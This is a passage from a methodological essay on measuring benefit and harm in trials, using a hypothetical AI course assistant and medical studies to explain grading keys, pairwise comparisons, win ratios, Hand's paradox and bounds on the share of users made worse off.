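The AI arm therefore leads by 5 + 0.25(*x* − *y*), so it does better when *y* is less than *x* + 20. Hamasaki and colleagues use the term "tipping boundary" for the border between grades that favour one treatment and grades that favour the other.

| Credit for project only (*x*) | Credit for skill only (*y*) | Lead of the AI arm |
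|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | +15 |
| 50 | 50 | +5 |
| 45 | 55 | +2.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 30 | 70 | −5 |

This line is more useful than a single verdict because students can disagree about the credits and still use the same result. A student who wants to program for a living might choose 30 and 70, while a classmate who needs the course only for his degree might choose 70 and 30. If results don't depend on students' values, she can expect to do worse with the assistant by her own credits, and he can expect to do better by his. With equal numbers of each, the average lead would be 5 points, and reporting only that average would hide the expected loss for half the students. The evaluator can ask students for their credits, using the methods for finding out what users would trade, and count how many fall on each side of the line.

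The table also shows where ranks mislead. If a student grades the project 45 and the skill 55, the DOOR probability based on her ranking is 48.5%, which favours the control arm. By her grades, however, the AI arm leads by 2.5 points. The assistant gets 5% more students to the best outcome and leaves 5% fewer with the worst, and those changes matter more to her than the small difference between the two middle outcomes. The DOOR probability misses this because it counts every win equally, however small the difference in grades.

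Some evaluators avoid credits by choosing a single pass-or-fail outcome, but that is also a grading key, with 0 and 100 as the only possible scores. The AI arm leads by 30 points if "pass" means finishing the project, trails by 20 if it means keeping the skill, and leads by 5 if it means both.

Sampling error makes the line less sharp than the formula alone would make it. With 200 students in each arm, the margin of error on the lead would be between 7 and 8 points. The trial would clearly favour the assistant if *x* exceeded *y* by about 10 or more, and the control arm only if *y* exceeded *x* by about 50. For students in between, the result would be inconclusive. The evaluator should draw this inconclusive band along with the line.

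Sometimes the same treatment leads under every reasonable set of credits. *Ceftazidime-avibactam as monotherapy or in combination for targeted treatment* compared one antibiotic with a combination in 123 intensive-care patients, without random assignment. After adjustment, fewer patients died on the combination (20.4% against 29.8%), but more survived with a relapse (9.7% against 2.6%). Of three grading keys, the one that put the most value on survival gave the combination its largest lead, 9.4 points. Even if a relapse earned no credit, the combination would still lead by about 2 points. None of the differences was significant, so the choice of credits mattered less here than the small number of patients.

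Students can also supply their own rankings. *A comparison of approaches to incorporate patient-selected and patient-ranked outcomes* (2025) describes versions of DOOR in which each patient ranks the outcomes by importance. The ranking must not depend on the treatment, so the evaluator should collect it before the lottery. But two people with different rankings may disagree about which of them did better. If an AI student who cares most about the project has only the project, and a control student who cares most about the skill has only the skill, each did better by their own ranking. Grades avoid this problem because the evaluator can score each student using that student's own credits, then compare the averages.

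### Subtracting the harm from the benefit

The statistician Christy Chuang-Stein proposed a simpler score in 1994, called benefit-less-risk analysis. Puhan, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for organizing and selecting quantitative approaches for benefit-harm assessment*, include it among 16 methods. Each patient gets 1 for a benefit or 0 for none, and a harm score between 0 and 1. The net score is

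benefit − *f* × harm

where *f* is the number of units of benefit that would make up for one unit of harm. In the course trial, with finishing the project as the benefit and losing the skill as the harm, the AI arm averages 0.80 − 0.50*f* and the control arm 0.50 − 0.30*f*. The assistant does better as long as *f* is below 1.5.

If the project is worth 40 points and the skill 60, the skill is worth 1.5 times as much as the project and the two arms tie, which is the same tipping line as before. *A Unified Framework for Classification of Methods for Benefit-Risk Assessment* finds that most methods in this field are special cases of one general formula, and that some are mathematically identical.

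Benefit-less-risk analysis is easy to explain, but it assumes that a harm lowers a person's score by the same amount whatever else happens to them. It can't represent a student for whom a finished project has little value without the skill to explain it at a job interview. Partial credit can, because she can give a score of 10 to the project alone, 40 to the skill alone and 100 to both together.

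If *f* is the same for everyone, the average benefit and the average harm are enough to compare the arms. The individual scores are still worth keeping because they show how many people in each arm scored low. Puhan and colleagues found that none of the 16 methods used the actual joint distribution of benefits and harms.

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) combine quality of life with time. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in worse health counts as less. Suppose a watch wearer's health would normally be weighted at 0.90 for the year, but anxiety lowers this to 0.82 for three months. Her year is then worth 0.88 QALYs, a loss of 0.02. Suppose also that the watch makes every wearer this anxious but saves 1 in 100 from a stroke that would have lost them 3 QALYs. The average wearer then gains 0.03 from prevented strokes and loses 0.02 to anxiety, a net gain of 0.01, even though 99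 in 100 wearers only lose.

QALYs are useful when harms differ in how long they last. But *An assessment of the benefit-risk balance of FOLFIRINOX in metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma* (Péron, Roy and colleagues, 2016) notes that QALYs require clearly defined health states and a weight for each, which are hard to settle when planning a trial. Researchers therefore seldom use QALYs as a trial's main outcome, and often consider them better suited to economic evaluation. QALYs also fit a study assistant poorly, since a student can lose a skill without any change in her health.

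### Comparing pairs one outcome at a time

In generalised pairwise comparisons, the evaluator ranks the separate outcomes by priority and compares each pair of people on the most important one, moving to the next if they tie. The net benefit is the share of pairs in which the treated person does better minus the share in which the treated person does worse. *Navigating the Landscape of Hierarchical Multi-Component Strategies* (2026) explains that this method uses the original outcomes, whereas DOOR first combines them into one category for each patient. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to define categories for the whole outcome.

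In the course trial, the two methods agree. Putting the project first and the skill second gives a net benefit of 45.5 − 28.5 = 17%, which is twice the DOOR probability minus 100%. Putting the skill first gives a net benefit of −3%.

The difference between the methods matters more for outcomes measured on a scale, such as months or test scores. Péron and colleagues applied pairwise comparisons to 342 patients with advanced pancreatic cancer, who received either gemcitabine or a harsher drug combination, FOLFIRINOX. For each pair of patients, the researchers compared survival first, counting only differences of more than two months. If the difference was smaller, or they couldn't tell which patient had survived longer, they compared each patient's worst side effect.

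| Step | FOLFIRINOX patient better | Gemcitabine patient better | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 54.4% | 26.9% | +27.4 |
| Worst side effect | 4.8% | 7.5% | −2.7 |
| Overall | 59.2% | 34.4% | +24.7 |

Side effects decided only about 12% of the pairs. Raising the survival threshold to six months lowered the net benefit to 16.8%, and counting every difference in survival, however small, raised it to 27.0%. FOLFIRINOX did better with every set of thresholds and priorities that the researchers tried, which is much more convincing than one favourable result.

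The choice of harms can matter as much as their order. *Benefit-risk balance of S-1 versus UFT as adjuvant chemotherapy* (Chiem, Alharazin and colleagues, 2026) compared two drugs given after surgery for rectal cancer. When survival without a relapse was ranked first, then severe symptoms, then severe laboratory abnormalities, the net benefit of S-1 was 8.8% (95% interval 2.7 to 14.9). When milder symptoms replaced the laboratory abnormalities, the net benefit fell to 1.8% and was no longer statistically significant. Mild harms are probably the most common ones in AI products too, so an evaluator who records only severe anxiety or complete loss of a skill could get a much more favourable result than one who also records milder harms.

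### How the order of outcomes hides harm

Pairwise comparisons do take account of whether the same people benefit and suffer harm, but not always in the way an evaluator would want. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2021), in *The Net Benefit of a treatment*, show this with an invented cancer trial. In the control arm, 20% of patients respond and nobody has side effects. In the treatment arm, 50% respond and 60% have side effects. The net benefit depends on who has them:

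| Who has the side effects | Response first | Side effects first |
|---|---|---|
| Responders, as far as possible | +12% | −68% |
| Responders and non-responders equally often | 0% | −48% |
| Non-responders, as far as possible | −12% | −28% |

When treated and control patients are compared in pairs, with response first, the treatment scores best if its side effects fall on the people it helps, because side effects count only in pairs that tie on response. A treated patient who responds ties with the 20% of control patients who also respond, while one who doesn't respond ties with the other 80%. The same side effect therefore counts four times as much in a patient who doesn't respond.

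This makes sense if every patient would accept the side effects in return for a response. If some wouldn't, the method gives little weight to exactly the patients who both respond and have side effects. The fourfold ratio also depends on how many control patients respond, which has nothing to do with how unpleasant the side effects are.

In a comparison of the lung cancer drug afatinib with chemotherapy in 83 Japanese patients, the sign of the net benefit depended on which outcome was ranked first. At six months, 81% of patients on afatinib were alive without progression of the disease, compared with 45% on chemotherapy, but 44% of those on afatinib had a severe rash or diarrhoea, compared with none on chemotherapy. Buyse and colleagues calculated a net benefit of +16% with progression first, which was not significant, and −26% with the side effects first. They see the choice of order as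 a strength, because it lets patients apply their own priorities. They are right about patients who would put any difference in one outcome above every difference in another. But most people would probably accept some loss of skill for a much better project and refuse a large loss for a slightly better one, and a strict order can't express that. Thresholds help, but grades express these trade-offs more directly.

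### The win ratio

The win ratio is the number of pairs the treated person wins divided by the number she loses. It became popular in heart trials, where researchers typically compare deaths first, then strokes, then hospital stays for heart failure. *Interpretational Challenges of the Win Ratio in Analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FDA has approved two heart drugs after trials whose main analysis used this kind of comparison.

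In the course trial, with the project first, the win ratio is 45.5 ÷ 28.5 = 1.6. With the skill first, it is 0.92, which favours the control arm because it is below 1. The win ratio excludes ties, so it can make a tiny effect look large. If the treated person wins 2% of pairs, loses 1% and ties in the other 97%, the win ratio is 2, but the net benefit is 1% and the DOOR probability is 50.5%. An evaluator who reports a win ratio should always report the ties too.

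Thomsen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a harm doesn't affect the result. Suppose everyone in the treatment arm suffers a severe illness but dies slightly later than everyone in the control arm. The treatment wins every pair despite the illness. They recommend also reporting each outcome separately, fixing the length of follow-up, and not combining outcomes of very different severity.

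The win ratio also depends on how much people's scores vary. If a treatment raises the average score by 1 point and the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the win ratio is 3.17. With a standard deviation of 2, the same gain gives a win ratio of 1.76. Some of that variation can be measurement error, so a short, unreliable anxiety questionnaire can make the same harm look smaller than a reliable one would.

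Comparing three products can even produce a circle. Thomsen and colleagues give this example, in which higher scores are better:

| | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Person 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Across all nine pairs, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 5 to 4. An evaluator choosing between three versions of an assistant could therefore find that each one loses to another. All three average 5, so comparing averages correctly gives a tie, provided that a point means the same everywhere on the scale.

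### A pair is two people

The most serious limit of DOOR probabilities, net benefits and win ratios is that each pair they compare consists of two different people, not the same person with and without the product. A DOOR probability of 58.5% therefore doesn't mean that 58.5% of students do better with the assistant than they would have without it.

The two figures can even point in opposite directions. Suppose a researcher could see three people's scores both ways:

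| | Without the tool | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| Cara | 3 | 0 | −3 |

Two of the three users score higher with the tool. But when every score with the tool is compared with every score without it, Ann's 2 is higher than one score, equal to one and lower than one. Ben's 3 is higher than two and equal to one, and Cara's 0 is lower than all three. Across the nine pairs, the score with the tool is higher in three, lower in four and equal in two. Statisticians call this Hand's paradox, after David Hand, who described it in 1992.

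The paradox can arise even when the gains outweigh the losses. In the example above, Cara loses more than Ann and Ben gain together, so one could argue that the pairs give the right answer. Thomsen and colleagues concede that any overall figure is questionable in an example of this kind, with one large loss and two small gains. But suppose three people score 1, 1 and 10 without the tool and 9, 9 and 0 with it. Two people gain 8 points each, one loses 10, and the average rises from 4 to 6, yet the tool still loses by 5 pairs to 4.

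A real trial can't distinguish the example of Ann, Ben and Cara from one in which the tool lowers one person's score from 1 to 0 and has no effect on anyone else. Both cases produce scores of 1, 2 and 3 in the arm without the tool and 0, 2 and 3 in the arm with it. The pairwise result is therefore the same, although two people improve in the first case and nobody improves in the second. To estimate the share of users made worse off, an evaluator has to make further assumptions or report a range of possible values.

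According to *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2026), the two kinds of comparison are guaranteed to agree only under strong assumptions, such as that the treatment changes everyone's score by the same amount. An evaluator who suspects that a product helps some users and harms others has reason to doubt that assumption.

### Matching people who are alike

One fix is to compare people only with others like them. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2026) gives an example in which a treatment helps every man and harms every woman, and two-thirds of the patients are men. Untreated women have better outcomes than all other patients, and treated women have the worst. When an evaluator compares every treated patient with every untreated one, the treated patient wins only if both are men, which happens in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of pairs, so the treatment appears to do more harm than good.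 If the evaluator instead compares men only with men and women only with women, the treated patient wins two-thirds of the time, which is the true share of patients who benefit.

Matching also removes the distortion that comes from comparing people who started at different levels. Suppose a course has equal numbers of weak and strong students, and the win ratio within each group is 3.17. Thomsen and colleagues give an example with these figures in which the win ratio for everyone together is only 2.18. It is lower because many pairs contain one weak and one strong person, and the results of those pairs mostly reflect who was stronger to begin with.

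When there are more than a few characteristics to match on, Even and Josse pair each person with the most similar person in the other arm. A lottery balances the arms only on average, so the evaluator still has to match people on whatever changes the product's effect. For a course assistant, this could include earlier programming experience, a baseline test score, and whether the student plans to ask for hints or answers. She must record these before the lottery because the assistant could change them.

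The method can change a study's conclusion. When Even and Josse applied it to CRASH-3, a trial of tranexamic acid in more than 12,000 people with head injuries, their measure showed a significant effect and the usual win ratio did not. With many characteristics, however, a person's closest match may still not be very similar, so Even and Josse also offer a version that predicts the range of outcomes for people with given characteristics instead of searching for a match.

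*Estimating conditional Mann-Whitney effects using pseudo-observation-based regression* (2026) uses a regression model for a similar purpose, estimating the chance that a treated patient does better than an untreated one, given the characteristics of both. But according to the paper, Hand's paradox can survive even a comparison of identical twins. Ann, Ben and Cara could have the same age, experience and test score and still react differently to the tool, in which case matching on those characteristics would leave the result at 4 to 3. As Even and Josse acknowledge, their measure equals the true individual comparison only under strong assumptions. One is that, among people with the same characteristics, a person's result without the product doesn't help predict her result with it. This is unlikely to hold for students, because someone who works hard without an assistant will probably work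 hard with one.

*Generalized Odds for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) focuses on the chance that a given patient benefits, which depends on the joint distribution of the patient's outcomes under treatment and control. In one of its examples, the usual comparison shows almost no effect, while comparing each patient's own two outcomes shows a substantial benefit. But a trial can't confirm how the two outcomes are linked, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation under several plausible assumptions about the link.

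Matching is easier to defend as a way to decide who should get a product. In *Optimal treatment regimes for the net benefit of a treatment*, Petit, Biau and Porcher (2025) estimate the net benefit among people with the same characteristics and recommend the treatment wherever that net benefit is positive. They apply this to a stroke trial to decide which patients should receive a clot-dissolving drug. A university could use the same approach to give full answers to students with some profiles and only hints to others. Some students would still get the wrong version, because people with the same profile can react differently.

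When comparing two arms overall, using average grades is safer than using pairs, because Hand's paradox can't arise with averages. For Ann, Ben and Cara, the average change and the difference between the average scores are both −1/3. However, the evaluator has to defend the distances between grades, which she can do by showing the tipping line. If she also reports the DOOR probability for the course assistant, she should describe 58.5% as the chance that a randomly chosen student with the assistant does better than a randomly chosen student without it, counting ties as half.

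## Estimating how many users end up worse off

Even a perfectly run trial with a million students couldn't show how many of them the course assistant harmed, because the evaluator never sees the same student with and without the assistant at the same time.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, uses the term "fraction negatively affected" for the share of people who do worse with a product than they would have without it. In his example, half the users shown each version of a website click. The new version might affect nobody, or it might make half the users start clicking and the other half stop. The trial data look the same either way. Kallus proves that a trial gives the exact fraction only if, for every type of person the evaluator can distinguish, the outcome in one of the arms is certain. Whether this fraction should decide policy is a separate and disputed question, as *Counterfactual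 Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) illustrates.

Seeing a gain and a loss in the same student also doesn't show that the assistant caused both. In the course trial, 35% of students with the assistant finished the project and lost the skill, but so did 10% of the control group, who had no assistant. Even without the assistant, some of the 35% would have finished the project, and some would have lost the skill.

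### From 50% down to 20%

The trial does set bounds. Without the assistant, 70% of students keep the skill, and with it 50% do. The share who lose the skill because of the assistant therefore lies between

lowest: 70% − 50% = 20%

highest: the smaller of 70% (keep it without the assistant) and 50% (lose it with the assistant) = 50%

The share of students harmed by the assistant equals the 20-point drop plus the share it taught to program, so at least 20% were harmed. At the upper limit, half the students lose the skill because of the assistant and 30% gain it. If the assistant had raised the share of students with the skill, the lowest possible share harmed would be zero.

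The same reasoning gives a range for the share of students who both gain a project and lose the skill because of the assistant. Each of these students belongs to four groups: the 50% who wouldn't finish without it, the 80% who finish with it, the 70% who keep the skill without it and the 50% who lose the skill with it. Their share can't exceed the smallest group's 50%, so the separate averages are consistent with anything from 0% to 50%.

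The evaluator can narrow the range because she recorded both outcomes for each student. The students being counted are those who would end up with only the skill without the assistant and only the project with it. In the control arm, 30% had only the skill, and in the AI arm, 35% had only the project. At most 30% of students can fit both descriptions, so the range shrinks to 0–30%.

Now suppose the assistant never causes anyone to lose a project and never improves anyone's skill. The second assumption implies that exactly 20% of students lose the skill because of the assistant. Those who also gain a project are among that 20%, so the range becomes 0–20%.

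The lower limit stays at zero throughout. The table shows two possible patterns of change among students that fit the trial's results and both assumptions.

| Without the assistant → with it | Nobody has both effects | As many as possible have both |
|---|---|---|
| Both → both | 20% | 40% |
| Both → project only | 20% | 0% |
| Project only → project only | 10% | 10% |
| Skill only → both | 25% | 5% |
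| Skill only → project only | 0% | 20% |
| Skill only → skill only | 5% | 5% |
| Neither → project only | 5% | 5% |
| Neither → neither | 15% | 15% |

In the middle column, everyone who loses the skill would have finished the project anyway. The students who gain a project either keep the skill or would have lacked it anyway. Without the two assumptions, the lower limit would rise above zero only if the 30% and the 35% added up to more than 100%, because otherwise the two groups would not have to overlap.

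With more outcomes, an evaluator needs a computer to search all the possible tables. Mathematicians call this kind of search optimal transport. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) describes how it gives the tightest possible bounds when each person has several outcomes, and *Statistical Inference in Causal Partial Identification with Smooth Densities* (2026) extends this to bounds that also use baseline characteristics.

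### Worse off on balance

A student who gains a project but loses the skill is worse off only if she values the skill more than the project. The evaluator therefore also needs bounds on the share of users who end up worse off overall. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen, 2023) gives formulas for these bounds when outcomes are ranked.

For students who rank the skill above the project, the share who end up with at least the skill falls from 70% to 50%, so at least 20% are worse off. At most 55% are, because the 45% who end up with both can't be worse off. For students who rank the project higher, the range is 0–55%, because the assistant doesn't lower the share who do at least as well as any given outcome in that ranking.

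The two assumptions about the assistant narrow these ranges a great deal:

| Students who value more | No assumptions | Both assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The skill | 20–55% worse off | 20% worse off |
| The project | 0–55% worse off | 0–20% worse off |

Students who value the project more than the skill are worse off only if they lose the skill without gaining a project. The share of this group who are worse off therefore depends entirely on how many of those who lose the skill also gain a project. It ranges from 0%, if all of them do, to 20%, if none do.

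The table assumes that students with different priorities respond to the assistant in the same way. A better approach is to ask students for their priorities before the lottery, calculate bounds for each group, and average the bounds, weighted by group size.

According to Gabriel and colleagues, usage data collected without random assignment can't show that anyone is worse off unless the evaluator can rule out hidden differences between users and non-users. Otherwise, the lower limit on the share of people harmed is always zero. They also give bounds for trials in which some people ignore their assignment, for example by never opening an app they were offered. If only 20% of those offered an app open it, and the offer doesn't affect the rest, the offer can't harm more than 20% of the group.

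### Assuming a link between the two outcomes

The range is wide because nobody knows how closely a student's result with the assistant matches her result without it. An evaluator can put a number on this link. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) uses the correlation between the two results and shows that the share harmed changes in a straight line with it. For the skill in the course trial,

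share who lose the skill because of the assistant = 35% − 22.9% × correlation

The trial's averages allow any correlation between about −0.65 and +0.65 between keeping the skill with the assistant and keeping it without, which gives the same range of 50% to 20% for the share of students worse off. If students who would keep the skill without the assistant are at least as likely as others to keep it with the assistant, the correlation isn't negative, and the upper limit falls to 35%. This assumption seems reasonable when hard work helps in both situations, but it fails if strong students get lazy with the assistant while weak students learn from it.

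Rank invariance is the much stronger assumption that the tenth-best student without the product would also be the tenth-best with it. For a yes-or-no outcome, it always gives the lowest possible share harmed, which is 20% here. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports that, under rank invariance, about 90% of borrowers would benefit if they had to repay in a structured way. The paper also reports bounds that don't need the assumption, which readers should look at first. Rank invariance is hard to believe for a study assistant, because two equally good students can end up ranked far apart if one asks for hints and the other copies answers.

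*Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes* (2026) shows that a closely related condition, comonotonicity, is weaker than other assumptions researchers have used to get exact answers. It also gives bounds that apply when the condition fails, but leaves most work on several outcomes at once to future research.

Some studies of AI report an exact share of cases in which it does harm, because they use a statistical model to estimate how each person would have answered alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) estimates that on 8.6% of tasks people would answer correctly alone but wrongly with GPT-4o, and that the reverse happens on 29%. With the smaller model Llama-3.1-8B, the figures are 12.3% and 25%. The paper attributes nearly all of the extra harm from Llama to its more frequent bad advice (58% of questions, against 31%), rather than to more gullible users.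 For a developer, this suggests improving the advice before teaching users to be sceptical. But the average scores with GPT-4o would fit equally well if it harmed nobody and helped on about 20% of tasks, so the 8.6% figure is only as reliable as the statistical model's estimates of how each person would have answered alone.

### Using what is known before the lottery

Baseline characteristics can narrow the range without any assumption about the link. The evaluator calculates the bounds for each type of student and then averages them. Suppose half the students in the course are experienced programmers and half are beginners:

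| | Can program alone, no assistant | Can program alone, after using it | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 95% | 50% | 45–50% |
| Beginners | 45% | 50% | 0–45% |
| All students | 70% | 50% | 22.5–47.5% |

The range for experienced students is narrow because nearly all of them would have had the skill, so those who lack it must have lost it because of the assistant. The overall lower limit rises because the beginners' average gain no longer offsets part of the experienced students' loss.

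Kallus applied this method to a French trial of help for unemployed people, where the outcome was a new job within six months. Replacing private counselling with public counselling slightly improved the average result. The lowest possible share of people harmed was zero when estimated without baseline characteristics, but above zero with them, even after allowing for sampling error. So a switch that looked harmless on average must have left some people without a job they would otherwise have found. The method can't identify these people, though Kallus suggests starting with the types of people whose average result got worse.

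This approach can go wrong when the groups are small. Even if the assistant has no effect, some groups will do worse with it by chance. The lower limit includes those groups but not the ones that do better by chance, so it tends to be too high. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) reports a simulation with 500 people in which the true share harmed was 0.1%, but plugging one algorithm's predictions straight into the formula gave an average range of 2.5–11.7%.

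Their remedy needs at most four groups to get the tightest bounds, however many characteristics the evaluator has. For each student, she predicts the chances of four results (keeping or losing the skill, with or without the assistant) and groups students by whichever result is most likely. She makes the predictions using one part of the data and counts actual results in the rest. Because the counting relies only on the lottery, bad predictions make the range wider than necessary but don't bias it the way plugging them directly into the bounds can.

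Liang and Wu tried this on a trial of HIV drugs, where the outcome was whether a patient's count of CD4 immune cells had risen after about 20 weeks. A two-drug combination added 12 percentage points to the share of patients whose count rose. The simple range for the share harmed was 0–43.6%, and using four groups narrowed it to 0.4–31.8%. Other prediction algorithms gave upper limits of up to 35.8%, so an evaluator should choose the algorithm in advance. The lower limit of 0.4% is well within sampling error of zero, and Liang and Wu conclude that the trial gives no evidence of harm.

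The method handles only yes-or-no outcomes, but an evaluator can still use it for students who gain a project and lose the skill. She records whether each control student ended up with only the skill and whether each AI student ended up with only the project. Within each group, she then bounds the share of students who would have had the first outcome without AI and the second with it.

### Measuring the same people several times

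A crossover trial observes each person with and without the tool, but at different times, and effects can carry over. Repeated measurement before the tool arrives avoids that problem. Callaway (2020), in *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data*, uses at least three periods. For the course assistant, it would work like this:

1. Measure students' unaided scores in two terms before they get the assistant. This shows how well a student's rank in one term predicts her rank in the next.
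2. Assume that the prediction would have been equally good for the third term if she hadn't got the assistant. Callaway calls this copula stability.
3. Give her the assistant in the third term, and measure her unaided score at the end.

The evaluator can now use her second-term score to learn something about both her actual third-term result and the one she would have had without the assistant. The score would reveal that missing result exactly if ranks never changed without the assistant, and would give no information about it if ranks changed at random.

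Callaway applied this method to American workers who lost their jobs in the Great Recession. In 2011, they earned 34% less on average than they would have otherwise. Without any assumption about how each worker's actual earnings relate to what they would have earned, from 0% to 81% of them could have been earning more than if they had kept their jobs. Using repeated measurements of each worker's earnings raised the lower limit to 10%. Because the job losses were not randomly assigned, this result also depends on correctly estimating what these workers would have earned on average.

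Copula stability would fail if the third term covered a new topic that reshuffled the class, or if students who had coasted for two terms began to work before a final exam. With a fourth term of data, the evaluator can check whether the pattern was stable earlier, but this can't prove it would have stayed stable. *Partial Identification of Distributional Treatment Effects in Panel Data* (Madigasekara, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to people who start and stop more than once. The paper applies it to exercise and body weight, but many people also use chatbots on and off.

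### Solving for the missing link

A single trial can sometimes give the exact share of users who end up worse off, if the evaluator has measured the right baseline variable. In Shahn and Madigan's *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025), this variable must predict the outcome without the product. But among people with the same outcome without the product, it must not help predict their outcome with the product.

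Suppose half the students have taken an earlier programming course. Of these, 90% can program alone without the assistant and 60% after using it. For the other half, the figures are 50% and 40%. Let *a* be the chance of having the skill after using the assistant for a student who would have it without the assistant, and *b* the chance for a student who wouldn't. If *a* and *b* are the same in both halves, then

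0.90*a* + 0.10*b* = 0.60

0.50*a* + 0.50*b* = 0.40

The solution is *a* = 0.65 and *b* = 0.15. So 35% of the students who would have had the skill lose it. They make up 0.70 × 0.35 = 24.5% of all students, while the assistant teaches the skill to 4.5%.

The estimate's weak point is the assumption that *a* is the same in both halves. Among students who would pass the skill test without the assistant, those who took the earlier course are more likely to pass easily, and so more likely to still pass after a term of relying on the assistant. Shahn and Madigan argue that the assumption can hold exactly only in unusual cases, and recommend testing how much the answer changes when it doesn't. The estimated share harmed rises to 27.9% if *a* is 10 points higher for students who took the earlier course, and falls to 21.1% if it is 10 points lower.

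Larger violations can produce impossible estimates. Shahn and Madigan analysed an experiment that mailed Americans appeals to vote, to see whether the mailings had deterred anyone from voting. Whether they used sex, age or past voting as the baseline variable, the estimated share of voters who would still vote after a mailing was above 100%. After they adjusted for other characteristics, the estimate was exactly 100%, meaning that the mailings deterred nobody. This is weak evidence, because the usual confidence interval is invalid when an estimate is at the limit of what is possible. The method also needs a lot of data. In their simulation with 10,000 people, the standard errors of *a* and *b* were still 5 to 7 percentage points.

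*The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (Wu and Mao, 2025) uses the same equations, but with one for each trial instead of one for each half of a class. The share of the control arm with the skill has to differ between trials, while *a* and *b* stay the same. Splitting one trial at random doesn't help, because the control results of the two parts would differ only by chance.

Three or more trials make it possible to test the assumption that *a* and *b* are the same at every university. With the values above, a university where 30% of students can program without the assistant should also have 30% who can after using it (0.30 × 0.65 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.30). If the third trial finds 45%, and chance can't explain the gap, *a* and *b* differ between universities. Passing this test doesn't prove that they are the same. Wu and Mao warn that different versions of a treatment, or differences in how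 closely people follow it, can break the assumption. This is a serious problem for AI products, because the developer may well update the model between trials.

Usage data can also help once the evaluator has a trial. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) builds on bounds that Tian and Pearl derived by combining the two kinds of data. Suppose that students outside the trial choose for themselves, about half use the assistant, and only 20% of all students lose the skill. In the trial's AI arm, 50% lost it. So at least 30% of students would lose the skill if given the assistant but keep it if they chose for themselves. Students who choose the assistant have the same outcome either way, so the 30% must be students who would choose not to use it, and giving it to them would harm them.

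This raises the lower limit on the share of students harmed from 20% to 30%. Since that share is 20% plus the share taught, the assistant teaches at least 10% of students. The calculation is valid only if students inside and outside the trial are alike, take the same test, and use the assistant in the same way.

### Harm through missed practice

A developer who learns that an assistant harms at least 20% of students will want to know why. They may have practised less, or the assistant may have harmed them in some other way, for example by teaching them bad habits. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, divide harm into two parts. Applied to practice, they are:

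- **Indirect harm:** with the assistant, the student has less skill than she would have had with the assistant and her usual amount of practice.
- **Direct harm:** even with her usual amount of practice, she would have less skill with the assistant than without it.

The share of users harmed directly and the share harmed indirectly don't add up to the total share harmed. Suppose the assistant's explanations would teach half the students to program if they kept practising, but they practise less and learn nothing. The assistant encourages bad habits in the other half but also gets them to practise more, so they keep their skill. Nobody is worse off overall, but half are harmed indirectly and the other half directly. An evaluator who looked only at the total would miss an easy improvement, which is to get the first half practising again.

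Yan and colleagues applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. They looked at adults' psychological distress and asked whether any harm came through the change in neighbourhood poverty.

| Harm | Estimated range | Range with sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Not through neighbourhood poverty | 32–46% | 27–54% |
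| Through neighbourhood poverty | 4–94% | 0–97% |
| Total | 34–48% | 31–52% |

The second row is almost uninformative. The figures in the other rows are surprisingly high for a programme that improved adults' mental health on average. For the total to be at least 34%, the voucher offer must have increased the share of people below some level of mental health by an average of 34 percentage points among adults with the same baseline characteristics. That is possible, but it would be good to check whether the result holds with fewer characteristics. The count also includes anyone whose distress rose even slightly.

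The method also assumes that, among students in the same arm with the same baseline characteristics, nothing else affects both practice and skill. The lottery doesn't guarantee this. A student who falls ill, for example, will practise less and learn less, and the analysis would count all of the lost learning as an effect of the missed practice.

A second lottery would avoid this. The evaluator could require a random half of the students with the assistant to do weekly exercises without it, roughly replacing the practice they would otherwise miss. Suppose 70% of students keep the skill without the assistant, 50% with the assistant alone, and 65% with the assistant and exercises. By the bounds from the start of this section, between 15% and 50% of students would lose the skill with the assistant alone but keep it if they also did the exercises. Between 5% and 35% would keep it without the assistant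 but lose it with the assistant, even if they did the exercises.

### What to report

The evaluator should report the range that relies only on the lottery, then how it changes under each assumption. For the course assistant, the report could look like this:

| Assumption | Lose the skill because of the assistant | Also gain a project because of it |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the lottery | 20–50% | 0–30% |
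| It never costs anyone a project | 20–50% | 0–30% |
| Students who would keep the skill without it are no less likely than others to keep it with it | 20–35% | 0–30% |
| It teaches the skill to at most 5% | 20–25% | 0–25% |
| It never teaches anyone the skill | 20% | 0–20% |
| It never teaches anyone the skill or costs anyone a project | 20% | 0–20% |

The ranges in the last row depend on the assumption about skill, and without it they return to their full width. Dropping the assumption about projects doesn't change them, so there is no need to argue about it. The skill assumption is also harder to defend, because the students at Middlebury scored higher on unaided tests after using AI. For every 1% of students whom the assistant teaches to program, the share it harms rises by one percentage point.

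Sampling error widens these ranges. With 200 students in each arm, the lower limit of 20% could be anywhere from about 11% to 29%, and the upper limit of 50% from about 43% to 57%. A larger trial would reduce the sampling error, but the range would still run from 20% to 50% however many students took part. The evaluator should also commit to her assumptions before she sees the results, since it is easy to justify whichever assumption gives the most welcome answer.

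## Deciding whether and how to deploy

Once the university has the results of the course assistant trial, it can release the assistant to everyone, offer it to students who know the results, redesign it, restrict it to some students, or withhold it. Each option suits different evidence:

| Option | Evidence that favours it |
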